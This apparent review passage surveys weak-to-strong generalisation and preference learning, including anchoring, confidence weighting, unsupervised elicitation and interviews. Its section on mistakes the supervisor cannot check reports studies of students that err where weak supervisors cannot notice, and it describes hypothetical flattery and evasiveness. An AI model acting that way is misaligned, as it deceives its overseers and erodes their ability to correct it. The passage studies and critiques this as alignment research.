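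A less accurate supervisor can therefore be the better teacher. A third nurse with an error of only 3, all of it from length, would leave the student with an error of 3, which is larger than the error it would have after learning from the first nurse. In Li and Cai's simulations, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly and 0.34 when they were structured.

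A developer cannot always tell which supervisor to use by looking at more unlabelled examples. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the correct answers differ, but the supervisors and the students trained on them give the same answers in both. A student trained on the first supervisor is better than that supervisor in one situation and worse in the other, so the developer needs some correct labels to tell which situation applies.

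These results come from mathematics and artificial data, and they don't apply directly to large language models. The larger students that Burns and colleagues trained copied fewer mistakes, even though a large model can represent almost any pattern in the labels, including errors. Being able to represent an error is therefore not enough for a student to learn it.

### Which faults average out

The faults in the labeller's judgments differ in how regular they are, and this largely determines what the student learns from them:

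| Fault | What a student tends to learn | Effect of more labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random lapses | The right ranking, with smaller leads | The ranking becomes more reliable |
| Patterned errors, such as favouring length or flattery | The bias, if the student can represent it | The bias becomes more certain |
| Unrelated factual mistakes | Roughly the same as from random lapses | The ranking becomes more reliable |
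| A false belief that affects many pairs | The wrong ranking for those pairs | The wrong ranking becomes more certain |

Factual mistakes appear twice because a false belief can affect one pair or thousands. Suppose the labeller is mistaken about a hundred unrelated drugs, each of which comes up once. If the mistakes favour no particular kind of reply, the student learns little from them.

Her belief about Hodgkin lymphoma produces consistent errors, so its effect depends on how many of her labels concern the disease. If only a few do, the student may apply the preference for true replies it learned from her other labels and rank the hopeful reply first. With several hundred, it would probably learn an exception for the disease, even if it had also learned the true prognosis.

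## Weak-to-strong experiments on preference labels

Students trained by a weaker model have usually gained much less when learning preferences than when learning to answer science questions. When Burns and colleagues trained reward models on a small model's labels for the ChatGPT comparisons, the students usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in size.

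Burns and colleagues improved the students by first training them to predict the text of every conversation and reply in the comparison data, without showing them which replies people had preferred. This raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model had the same extra training. When they also used the human labels to stop training each student at its best point, the PGR reached between 30% and 40%. Some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the extra training may also have leaked information about what good replies look like.

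The benefit of reading first fits the idea that labels work best when the student's internal representation already makes the relevant distinction clear. But Burns and colleagues list the difference in results between language tasks and preferences as an open question. Anthropic's AI agents later nearly closed the performance gap between two small models on chat preferences, so the low figures Burns and colleagues reported are not a limit.

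Four of the 22 language benchmarks came from a collection called ETHICS, which includes tasks such as judging whether an excuse is valid. These are the language tasks most like value judgments, but the published plots don't show whether students did as well on them as on science questions, because Burns and colleagues replaced the dataset names with numbers for confidentiality. EleutherAI repeated the experiment with open models, which provides only indirect evidence. On three of the ETHICS datasets, its supervisor, student and ceiling model all scored above 0.999, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. That left almost no gap to recover, so these datasets can't show whether a student improves on its supervisor's moral judgment.

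### When the dataset changes

A student might learn patterns specific to one dataset instead of a preference that also applies to others. To check for this, Le and colleagues trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on others with the same broad aim, either helpfulness (HelpSteer3, Anthropic Helpful and UltraFeedback) or harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). A Llama model with 1 billion parameters supervised one with 8 billion, and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion supervised one with 8 billion.

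Each dataset's own labels counted as correct, but these came from different authorities. Anthropic's labels record people's choices between two replies, HelpSteer3 has graded preferences from several annotators, and UltraFeedback relies on ratings by GPT-4. These are the accuracies of the Llama models that learned from HelpSteer3:

| Model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
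| Weak supervisor | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Student with plain training | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Student with anchoring | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Strong model trained on HelpSteer3's own labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Strong model trained on the test dataset's own labels | 79.3% | 72.6% | 77.3% |

The plainly trained student beat its supervisor on HelpSteer3 but was little better than guessing on Anthropic Helpful. Le and colleagues conclude that testing a student only on its original dataset can miss failures on others. Their full results suggest a narrower conclusion, because students generally kept their lead over their supervisors on new datasets, although both were often much less accurate there. Across all 24 transfers, plainly trained students beat their supervisors by an average of 2.4 points, compared with 1.2 on the original datasets.

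On a new dataset, plainly trained students were on average 6.4 points less accurate than a strong model trained on that dataset's own labels. Better labels would not have prevented most of this loss, because strong models trained on the original dataset's correct labels were still 5.2 points behind. The weak labels accounted for only about 1.2 points.

Some of the loss may come from differences between the datasets rather than a failure to learn. The preferred replies in HelpSteer3 are about seven times as long as those in Anthropic Helpful, and the datasets also differ in their prompts and instructions to annotators. A student could learn exactly what HelpSteer3's annotators wanted and still disagree with Anthropic's annotators, just as a student that had learned our labeller's standards would disagree with a doctor who values reassurance more.

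### Anchoring the student

Le and colleagues suspected that training on weak labels pulls the student towards the peculiarities of one dataset and away from more widely useful knowledge. Their remedy, *representation anchoring*, keeps a frozen copy of the student from before training and penalises the student for drifting away from it:

total penalty = preference penalty + λ × drift

The drift is the average squared difference between the two models' internal activations as they process each reply, and λ sets how heavily it is penalised. The student can still learn the preference, but the penalty grows as it reorganises its representation of the text.

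Anchoring came first or tied for first in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other methods. It also improved results on a more practical test, in which a model trained on HelpSteer3 had to pick the best of four replies from UltraFeedback. The anchored model succeeded 48.9% of the time, compared with 45.2% for the model trained without anchoring and 25% for random guessing.

Anchoring did not always help. The Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 with anchoring was 2.6 points less accurate on Anthropic Helpful than its supervisor, while the one trained without anchoring was about as accurate as the supervisor. When the Llama student was trained on Anthropic Helpful, anchoring more than halved its gain on HelpSteer3. Stronger anchoring usually made students worse, presumably because they could not adapt enough to the labels.

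Anchoring would help in the labeller's case if the student already represented the difference between a patient who wants a prognosis and one who wants help telling her children. It might do little to correct the labeller's bias towards long replies, because the student also represents length before training.

### A PGR of 1,537.5%

The study's unusually high PGR of 15.375 came from a Qwen student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF with the confidence loss. The supervisor was right on 87.97% of test pairs, the ceiling model on 88.05% and the student on 89.20%. The PGR is the student's gain over the supervisor, 1.23 points, divided by the ceiling model's gain of only 0.08 points.

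The test set has 1,222 pairs, so the ceiling model's lead over the supervisor is about one pair. The student was right on about 15 more pairs than the supervisor. If the ceiling model had been right on two fewer pairs, the same student would have had a PGR of about −1,500%. On Anthropic Harmless, the student was slightly less accurate than its supervisor.

The word "ceiling" is also misleading here. Five of the 12 plainly trained students beat the ceiling model on their original dataset. The small Llama supervisor trained on RAIL was right on 93.6% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, while the large Llama model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's own labels was right on 89.3%. Training a model on a dataset's own labels therefore does not always give the best accuracy it can reach on that dataset, and a PGR near 1 may mean only that the student matched a poorly trained comparison model.

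### Trusting the confident labels

Weak labels may be more useful if the student pays most attention to those the supervisor is sure about. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a small model on 30% of a set of human comparisons and had it label the rest. They then trained a larger assistant directly on these labels, without a separate reward model, and gave each label the weight

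weight = 2 × (p − 0.5)

where p is the probability that the small model gives to the reply it prefers. A label with a probability of 95% has a weight of 0.9, and one with a probability of 55% has a weight of 0.1.

In seven of eight comparisons, the assistants trained this way beat those trained on all the human labels, by 1.0 to 12.3 percentage points. In the eighth, which combined Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, they lost by 2.0 points. In a separate test, keeping only the 30% of labels with the highest confidence also worked better than using human labels.

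This does not show that a small model knows what people want better than people do. The small models agreed with the human labels on only 63% to 69% of pairs. The study's final measure of success used a *gold reward model*, which other researchers had already trained to score replies, instead of those labels. The result was the percentage of prompts on which this model scored the assistant's reply higher after preference training than before.

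The small model may have averaged out the annotators' lapses, as Goldberg's regressions did for psychologists, or it may have learned simple features that the gold reward model also scores highly. Asking the original annotators to compare the finished assistants' replies would help separate these explanations. The assistants also had different starting points, because each was first trained to imitate the replies chosen in its own set of labels. The percentages therefore may not measure improvement from the same baseline, and they come from single runs.

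Confidence weighting could also remove the close calls, which reveal the most about a tacit preference. A small model trained on the labeller's choices would probably be least sure about those pairs, so the weighting would give them little or no influence on training. The assistant might then learn her obvious preferences with less noise but learn almost nothing about how she decides the close calls.

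### Mistakes the supervisor cannot check

A student can also look well trained because it makes its mistakes where the supervisor can't notice them. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens when a student has two conflicting goals. Small models from the GPT-2 and OPT families taught larger ones to prefer harmless replies. In one version, an extra term in the training loss pushed the student towards harmful replies. In another, the student also learned from 4,000 comparisons that rewarded helpfulness.

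The researchers compared each student with one that had learned only harmlessness, treating the dataset's own labels as correct. They looked at the pairs that the harmlessness-only student got right but the student trained under the conflict got wrong. Their *deception score* is the share of these new mistakes for which a strong model trained on correct labels gave the right answer a probability of at least 75% and the weak supervisor gave it less than 75%.

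Most scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5. They rose as the student became stronger or the supervisor weaker. The effect also appeared when the student was trained only on the supervisor's choices, not its probabilities. Training through an intermediate model reduced the effect somewhat.

A high deception score does not by itself show that a student is deceiving its supervisor. Suppose that on 40% of test pairs, the strong model is confident and the supervisor is not. A student whose new mistakes fell at random would then have a deception score of 0.4. The share of such pairs grows with the difference in ability, so the score could rise even if students never responded to what their supervisors knew. Yang and colleagues give this as one of two possible reasons for the trend. The other is that stronger students increasingly tend to deceive.

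The pattern would be a problem for the labeller even without any intent to deceive. A student that learned from both her labels and patients' ratings might become evasive only about diseases she does not understand, so she would find nothing wrong with the replies she could judge.

*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) later adapted this idea but did not repeat the experiment. The researchers used a Llama model with three billion parameters to supervise one with eight billion, without adding a conflicting goal. They compared four combinations of training methods on each of two harmlessness datasets and treated held-out human labels as correct. They measured the share of the larger model's mistakes in which it gave the right reply a probability below 25% while the supervisor's probability was between 25% and 75%.

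This share ranged from 0.2% to 45.7% across the eight settings. It was higher where the student's confidence varied more, with a rank correlation of 0.93, or 0.89 without the most extreme setting. Osooli and colleagues suggest that this variance could serve as an early warning. The worst combination of training methods differed between the datasets, which they take as a sign that the supervisor's training affects where these mistakes occur.

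The evidence is weak because the students were wrong on 47% to 56% of the held-out pairs, about as often as a coin toss. When a model is guessing, more extreme confidence will produce more confident mistakes, whatever its supervisor knows. In the most extreme setting, more than a fifth of the student's probabilities must have been below 25%, but their reported standard deviation looks too small to allow this. Osooli and colleagues call their correlations exploratory and do not interpret the mistakes as proof of strategic intent.

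### Whose preference counts as correct

These studies differ in method, but they all judge the student by something other than what its supervisor meant:

| Study | Weak supervisor | What counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Smaller models from the GPT-4 family | Choices of the people who labelled ChatGPT's data |
| Le and colleagues | Llama 1B and Qwen 1.7B | Each dataset's labels, from people or AI models |
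| Afzali and colleagues | OPT 125M and Qwen 0.5B | Scores from a separate reward model |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 and OPT models | The harmlessness dataset's labels |
| Osooli and colleagues | Llama 3B | Held-out human labels |

The small models make mistakes because they lack the ability to predict other people's choices. The labeller, however, has her own view of when candour should give way, and her labels express it badly. These experiments have no equivalent of that view, because nobody has measured any values of the small model's own separately from its labels.

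Scoring a student against popular answers instead of the labeller's intended preference can reverse which student looks better. Suppose her intended preference matches what most people want on 80 of 100 new pairs and differs on the other 20. A student that ignored her labels and always gave the popular answer would recover her preference on only 80 pairs. But if the popular answers counted as correct, as they roughly do in most of these experiments, that student would score 100, and a student that had learned her preference perfectly would score 80. Weak-to-strong experiments therefore reward a student for replacing its supervisor's judgments with common ones. That is helpful when the supervisor is a small model that makes many mistakes, but harmful when the supervisor is a person with unusual but considered values.

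Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024), in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, also warn of important differences between existing experiments and the real problem of alignment. Burns and colleagues suggested checking their results by having children of about eight or nine supervise the strongest models, which would introduce human errors. But if adults' answers still counted as correct, the children would again be supervisors who lacked ability, and the experiment would not measure whether the stronger model had learned what the children wanted.

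EleutherAI points out that even when a student generalises well, someone has to verify that it has, using a more reliable signal than ordinary human supervision. For a personal preference, that signal could come from the supervisor's own careful review, or an experimenter could choose the preference in advance.

### An experiment with a known value

Suppose an experimenter writes a rule for ranking replies to patients and keeps it from the student. The rule gives two points for candour and one for comfort, except on the day of a diagnosis, when comfort gets four. This exception applies even if the patient asks about survival, and the experimenter first checks that most people would not make this exception. The experimenter knows how candid, comforting and long each reply is, so the rule determines the intended label for every pair.

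A program then labels the training pairs with controlled mistakes. In one set it flips labels at random, in another it adds three points to the longer reply's score, and in a third it applies the rule with a false belief about one disease. Each set should have the same share of wrong labels, so that only the kind of error differs. The experimenter trains students of several sizes on each set, and also tests them before training to see how they rank the replies without any labels.

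The most informative test pairs are those where the rule, the faulty labels and popular opinion disagree. With the length error, and a choice between a candid reply and a comforting one, three kinds of pair would separate the main possibilities:

| Test pair | Intended choice | Supervisor's label | Popular choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary message, comforting reply longer | Candid | Comforting | Candid |
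| Day of diagnosis, equal lengths | Comforting | Comforting | Candid |
| Day of diagnosis, candid reply longer | Comforting | Candid | Candid |

A student that imitates its supervisor will be right only on the second kind of pair, and one that relies on popular opinion will be right only on the first. To be right on all three kinds, a student has to learn the unusual exception from the labels and discount the effect of length. Overall accuracy could hide which kinds a student gets wrong, so the experimenter should report accuracy on each kind separately.

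The experiment also needs a second supervisor who gives the same labels but really values length, perhaps because she thinks a frightened patient deserves a full answer. On the first and third kinds of pair, she intends the opposite choices from the first supervisor. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that a student that sees only the labels cannot be right about both supervisors on these pairs. Any success in discounting length would therefore reflect what the student assumed about people before training. The labels do contain evidence for the exception for the day of diagnosis, however.

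Earlier experiments used parts of this design. Shah and colleagues gave simulated people known goals and biases, but these people moved through grids, and the learner had not been trained on text about human values. Wu controlled the share of wrong preference labels but treated an existing dataset's labels as correct. Burns and colleagues controlled which science questions had wrong labels, but those questions had factual answers.

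A program is still a poor substitute for a human supervisor, because a student model may predict a person's mistakes more easily than a program's. A more realistic experiment would have people label pairs and correct them until they applied the exception reliably, without ever stating it. The experimenter would then know a preference that the labellers could apply but perhaps not describe, and the labellers would make natural mistakes when tired or rushed. People may abandon a rule learned in an afternoon more easily than a value they have held for years, so the experimenter should also ask the labellers to review their choices at the end, in case they had come to prefer a rule of their own.

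## What the stronger model already knows about human values

A stronger model cannot tell from labels alone whether its supervisor values long replies or picks them by mistake. It can still make a good guess, because its pretraining text describes what people care about and how their judgment goes wrong. This helps only if what it learned in pretraining fits the particular supervisor.

### Recognising a mistake

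The name *mistake theory* comes from an online discussion of weak-to-strong training. Suppose a student is almost sure that the labeller will prefer one of two replies because that reply subtly flatters her. Ordinary reinforcement learning would teach an assistant to flatter her, but a student that has learned how flattery affects people could infer that it makes her misjudge replies without improving them. It could then stop flattering her, even though it predicts that she would reward flattery. Similarly, if she favours comforting replies only at the end of a long shift, the student could attribute this to fatigue and rely more on the labels she gave when rested.

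Knowledge of psychology helps the stronger model predict and explain the supervisor's labels. To decide whether she would accept the explanation as a good reason, the model also needs to know her values. Flattery is an easy case, because few people would defend choosing a reply by saying it flattered them. Length is harder, because a longer reply is sometimes better.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tested a simple version of the idea. They used questions designed to trigger known biases, such as anchoring, in which a first number or impression has too much influence on a judgment. Each question had a sound answer and a biased one, and simulated labellers preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A language model then estimated how likely each label was to reflect a bias, and the reward model used this estimate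 to set β in

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with an extra factor, β, which is close to 1 for a trustworthy label and close to 0 for a suspicious one. If three biased labels each have a β of 0.1 and one sound label has a β of 0.9, the sound label has more influence on training than the other three together.

On the larger of two datasets, a model gave the sound answer 42.4% of the time before either kind of training, about 1.7% after ordinary training on the biased labels, and 67.6% after training on the adjusted labels. The gain depended on whether the judging model could recognise the bias. Compared with ordinary training, the adjustment improved accuracy by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias that the judging model identified more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four kinds on which it was little better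 than guessing.

The experiment shows that a model can discount a mistake it recognises, but these mistakes were unusually easy to define because every question had an accepted answer. The researchers also used 20 annotated examples of each bias to correct the judge where it was consistently wrong. Giving a label less weight does not reverse it, so if a labeller chose the biased answer every time, the remaining evidence would still favour that answer.

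Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, but say they do so only where long-running psychological research has found that people choose less rationally. That defence works for anchoring, but no such research establishes when a labeller should put comfort before candour.

### Labels without a supervisor

If a model already knows what people value, it may not need a supervisor's labels at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had pretrained models label examples themselves and then fine-tuned the models on those labels. Their method, *internal coherence maximization* or ICM, searches for labels with a high score on

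score = α × mutual predictability − contradictions

Mutual predictability measures how well the model can guess each label from all the others. It is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives to the labels. Contradictions are pairs of labels that cannot both be right, such as marking A better than B and B better than A. The number α sets the balance between the two terms.

For example, a model might label the claims "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests". If the first is labeled true, the model will predict that the second is true too. Labeling both false would also be consistent, but a pretrained model assigns that a lower probability.

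The search works as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Pick another example, or one that already has a label, and give it the label that the model considers most likely in view of the rest.
3. Resolve any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the overall score rises. If the score falls, keep the change only sometimes, and less often as the search goes on.
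5. Repeat from step 2, and finally fine-tune the model on the labels.

Wen and colleagues trained a model on its own labels for a dataset in which people had judged which of two replies was more helpful and harmless. It reached 68.0% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for the same model trained on human labels. They also trained a reward model for Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels and used it to train an assistant. Another Anthropic reward model gave this assistant about the same average score as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on mathematics and coding.

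The 68.0% measures agreement with the majority of four annotators, whereas each human training label came from one person. A model can do well on this test by knowing what most people prefer. This is good evidence that models learn common preferences in pretraining, but it doesn't show that the method can find a preference that only one supervisor holds.

In fact, the researchers designed a test to show that it can't. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. The model did no better than guessing, since nothing in the task revealed this person's taste. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves a related result, that methods of this kind succeed when the model's prior approximates the process that produced the data well.

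A model can also settle on the wrong concept even when the instructions name the right one. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) asked models which political statements were factually correct. With nearly every method, the answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When they asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, the answers from most methods matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness. A method similar to ICM that needs less compute followed the instructions for the comments but failed on the political statements. They didn't test ICM itself.

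The same thing could happen with replies to patients. Labels that always favour the longer reply are easy to predict from one another and never contradict each other, so a high coherence score would not show that the model had found candour. The model's confidence might not reveal the problem either. When Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematical solutions with political opinions, the methods' confidence was roughly the same for both. They warn that such failures may go unnoticed in practice, because people would use these methods mainly where they have no correct labels to check against.

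### Predicting one person's answers

A supervisor needs a student that knows her preferences as well as common ones. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, measured how closely models can predict individuals. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, which covers topics such as religion, family and politics, and answered them again two weeks later. The current version of the study, revised in 2026, mainly uses Claude Opus 5.5 to predict their answers:

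| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer among participants | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts, such as age, race and political party | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same information, with a smaller model fine-tuned on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

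The last row is the right benchmark, rather than a perfect score, because people do not always answer consistently. An accuracy of 72.8% is less than seven points below what Park and colleagues would get by asking the same person again.

A model could exceed the retest rate. Suppose a woman gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time and departs from it at random. Two of her answers will agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, but a model that always predicted her usual answer would be right 90% of the time. The retest rate is lower because either of her two answers can be a random departure, while the model always predicts her usual one. If every survey question offered two answers and people were equally unsteady on all of them, a model could reach about 88% accuracy when the retest rate was 79.5%.

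Even if a model predicted a person's answers more often than the person repeated them on a retest, that would not show that it had recovered an intended preference, because the person's usual answer may rest on a false belief. The retest rate also depends on the delay between tests, since remembering first answers inflates it and changes of mind lower it.

People's unsteady answers do not explain all of the models' errors. On questions with ordered answers, such as levels of agreement, people's two sets of answers correlated at 0.76, and the best prompted simulation's answers correlated with theirs at 0.64. Dividing 0.64 by the square root of 0.76 corrects for people's unsteadiness and gives 0.73. Also correcting for the simulation's own variation gives 0.74. If unsteadiness were the only problem, the corrected correlation would be 1.

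With too little information about a person, the model simulates a generic person instead. When Park and colleagues gave it only demographic facts, its simulation agreed with the person 61% of the time and with a generic simulation, given no information about them, 75% of the time. With the interview and survey answers, it agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the generic simulation 64% of the time. Even a fairly short account may help, since removing a random 80% of each interview lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

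Richer information made the models better at predicting opinions and personality, but not choices in games played for real money. None of the prompted simulations predicted these choices better than the group average did. Labelling replies resembles both tasks, because the labeller judges what is good and also makes a choice under particular conditions. The survey results may therefore not hold for preference labels.

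### When the student expects too much of people

On average, the simulations also overestimated how closely participants' choices in the games would match those that would earn the most money. Neither the interviews nor the survey answers corrected this.

Earlier models also overestimated how rational people are. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked several of them to predict which of two gambles people would choose, using nearly 10,000 problems that real participants had answered. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with choosing the gamble worth more on average, but only 0.48 with people's actual choices. When the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions became less rational and closer to the human participants' choices.

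*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found a similar pattern in business tasks such as deciding how much stock to order. The models reproduced people's biases, but on average their choices were closer to the best decision than people's were.

Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. They described people choosing between groups of sweets and asked which choices showed the strongest liking for a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with human observers' ranking, and both closely matched a mathematical model that assumes people choose nearly rationally. This assumption was reasonable for the sweets, because the observers had no reason to suspect a mistake, but it is riskier for a labeller who has been reading distressing messages all day and may make mistakes.

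If the student underestimates how often the labeller makes mistakes, it can treat a single mistake as a real preference. Suppose it initially assigns a 10% probability to her really preferring evasion in some kind of case, and she then marks an evasive reply as the better of a pair. If the student assumes that she mislabels only 2% of such pairs, her label is 49 times as likely if she prefers evasion as if she doesn't, and the probability rises to 84%. If it assumes that she mislabels one in four, the same label raises the probability only to 25%.

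Another person who checks the student's conclusion may not catch this error. People make much the same inference from other people's choices, so the checker might also assume that she had a good reason.

Models may also infer a preference from choices that don't show one. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one version, they told the models that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone who wanted more money would choose the same, yet the models then favoured Tenits in their own choices. However, the prompt also included the statement that people "tend to treat them differently", which hints at a preference.

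The models also copied loss aversion, the habit of giving losses more weight than equal gains, from scientific abstracts that described it as a bias. The more loss aversion an abstract reported, the more the models showed. This is a problem for mistake theory, which relies on a model to discount errors it has read about. But the models were instructed to answer using only the abstract, so they may have taken the study's participants as an example to follow. A student asked to identify the labeller's mistakes might make better use of the same knowledge.

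### Replacing an unusual value with a typical one

The main danger of relying on the prior is that the student will correct values that are unusual but not mistaken. Suppose the labeller, like the supervisor in the proposed experiment, puts comfort first on the day of a diagnosis and stands by this, although most people would put candour first. The student's prior gives a 95% probability that she shares the typical view.

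Only pairs on which the two views disagree can change these odds. Suppose her labels on such pairs follow her own view 70% of the time, and the student expects someone with the typical view to be equally consistent. Each label for the comforting reply then multiplies the odds in favour of the unusual view by 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33, and each label for the candid reply divides them by the same factor. In a representative set of ten labels, seven favour comfort and three favour candour. The three candid labels cancel three of the comforting ones, and the remaining four multiply the odds by about 30, which is enough to overcome the initial 19 to 1 against the unusual view.

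The average number of labels needed to reach even odds is

n = ln(19) / ((0.7 − 0.3) × ln(0.7 / 0.3)) ≈ 8.7

The numerator is the strength of the prior, and the denominator is the average evidence from one label, both in logarithms. After about nine relevant labels, the student gives even odds to her actual view and the typical one. After about 17, it gives her actual view the probability it first gave the typical one. If one pair in a hundred concerns the day of a diagnosis, getting nine relevant labels takes about 900 labels in all.

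Her consistency matters more than the strength of the prior:

| Initial odds for the typical view | Labels that follow her own view | Relevant labels needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 19 to 1 | 90% | About 2 |
| 19 to 1 | 70% | About 9 |
| 19 to 1 | 55% | About 147 |
| 999 to 1 | 70% | About 20 |

A student could therefore learn an unusual value from a few well-chosen labels if the supervisor applies it consistently. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) found something similar when using ICM to infer the typical opinions of 13 countries. The inferred labels worked as well on average as the countries' real survey answers when given to a model as examples to follow, but they worked badly for Nigeria. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by more than 30 points, to 70%, when the researchers supplied four real answers to questions on which the model was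 least certain. Four answers to randomly chosen questions gave only 42%.

These figures come from a single configuration of the search, and the researchers chose Nigeria because it was among the lowest-scoring countries, so some of the improvement may be luck. The test also counted each country's most common answers as correct, so a model could score well and still misrepresent a Nigerian with unusual opinions. Mahbub and colleagues leave the values of individuals to future work.

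Knowing how people err can make an unusual value much harder for the student to learn. In the calculation above, the student expected someone with the typical view to mark the comforting reply only 30% of the time. But it might suspect that, on the day of a diagnosis, pity leads the labeller to mark comforting replies against her own better judgment. If it expects pity to raise that rate to 60%, it needs about 136 relevant labels to reach even odds between pity and an unusual value. If it expects a rate of 70%, the two explanations predict the same labels, so the odds stay at 19 to 1 against the unusual value however many labels she gives.

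## Asking the supervisor instead of only inferring

If pity and a considered value would lead the labeller to mark the same replies, the student cannot tell from her ordinary labels which one is influencing her. It can instead ask her a question that she would answer differently depending on which it was. For example, before she reads any messages that day, it could ask how a colleague should reply to patients on the day of a diagnosis. If pity for a particular patient had been swaying her, she might now recommend candour.

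### Choosing the comparison

Suppose the labeller usually picks long evasive replies over short candid ones, and the student has two explanations. She may prefer evasion by one point and ignore length, or she may prefer candour by two points while length adds three to the longer reply. Both explanations put the long evasive reply one point ahead, so further pairs of this kind teach the student nothing. It can learn more by cutting the same two replies to equal length:

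| What the student shows her | Chance she picks the candid reply if she prefers evasion | Chance she picks it if length sways her |
|---|---|---|
| Long evasive reply, short candid reply | 27% | 27% |
| The same replies at equal length | 27% | 88% |

If the student starts with even odds and the supervisor picks the candid reply in three such pairs, the odds that length was swaying her rise to about 35 to 1. The trimming must remove only padding. If it also removed the comforting sentences, the student couldn't tell which change affected her choice.

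Whether length should count is still for her to decide, once the student shows her both choices side by side.

Statisticians have long studied how to choose informative questions. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) adapts methods for planning experiments to decide which lists of items people should judge when human answers are expensive. Another approach, described in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, is to ask people which features mattered to them as well as which option they preferred. If someone says they prefer a mushroom for its colour and shape, the learner can infer that its weight may not matter to them. That inference is riskier with the labeller, who could sincerely mention candour without noticing that length affected the choice.

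### Interviews led by a model

A language model can also invent its questions during the conversation. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) named this approach *generative active task elicitation*. In its experiments, GPT-4 questioned people for five minutes about which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. Depending on the version, it made up borderline cases, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open-ended questions. For comparison, other participants wrote a description of their preferences, and some in the article task labelled existing examples.

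The 388 participants then judged new cases. GPT-4 read what each person had said or written and estimated the probability that they would answer yes to each case. The researchers measured the probability it gave to the person's actual answer and how quickly that probability rose during the five minutes.

All three kinds of question improved the predictions compared with asking nothing, although for email addresses only asking about borderline cases made a statistically significant difference. Yes-or-no questions did better than written descriptions in every task, but the study was too small to confirm this for the moral task. Some people described their own preferences incorrectly. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". People also overestimated how much their descriptions covered. In the article task, their average rating of that coverage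 fell from 5.3 to 3.9 out of 7 after they saw the test cases.

Participants could reread their interviews while they judged the new cases. Li and colleagues told them to trust their intuition if it differed from what they had said earlier, but could not check whether they followed this instruction. Some of the agreement may therefore come from people trying to be consistent with their interviews. Park and colleagues used a two-week retest, which is a more demanding standard.

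Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, let people correct the model's conclusions as it learns. A language model first lists reasons for choosing each option in many pairs and condenses them into ten or fifteen dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or emotional depth for films. After each choice, the person sees what the model would infer from it, on a scale that runs from "prefer to skip" to "love". One version lets people keep or remove each inference, and another lets them change its strength. The model then looks for the weights θ that minimise

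misfit with the choices + (λ/2) × ‖θ‖² + (μ/2) × ‖θ − θ̄‖²

Here θ̄ is the set of weights implied by the labeller's corrections, λ penalises large weights, and μ sets how strongly the corrections count. If the labeller removed "prefers long replies" every time it appeared, the value for length in θ̄ would be zero, and the last term would pull the student's weight for length towards zero even though the labeller's choices favoured long replies.

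In preregistered experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, the named dimensions predicted new choices better than random ones did, and people's corrections could improve the predictions further. Participants also preferred the resulting profiles of themselves in direct comparisons. Neither experiment used chatbot replies, where the method may be weaker, since its dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between replies, compared with 14% to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines.

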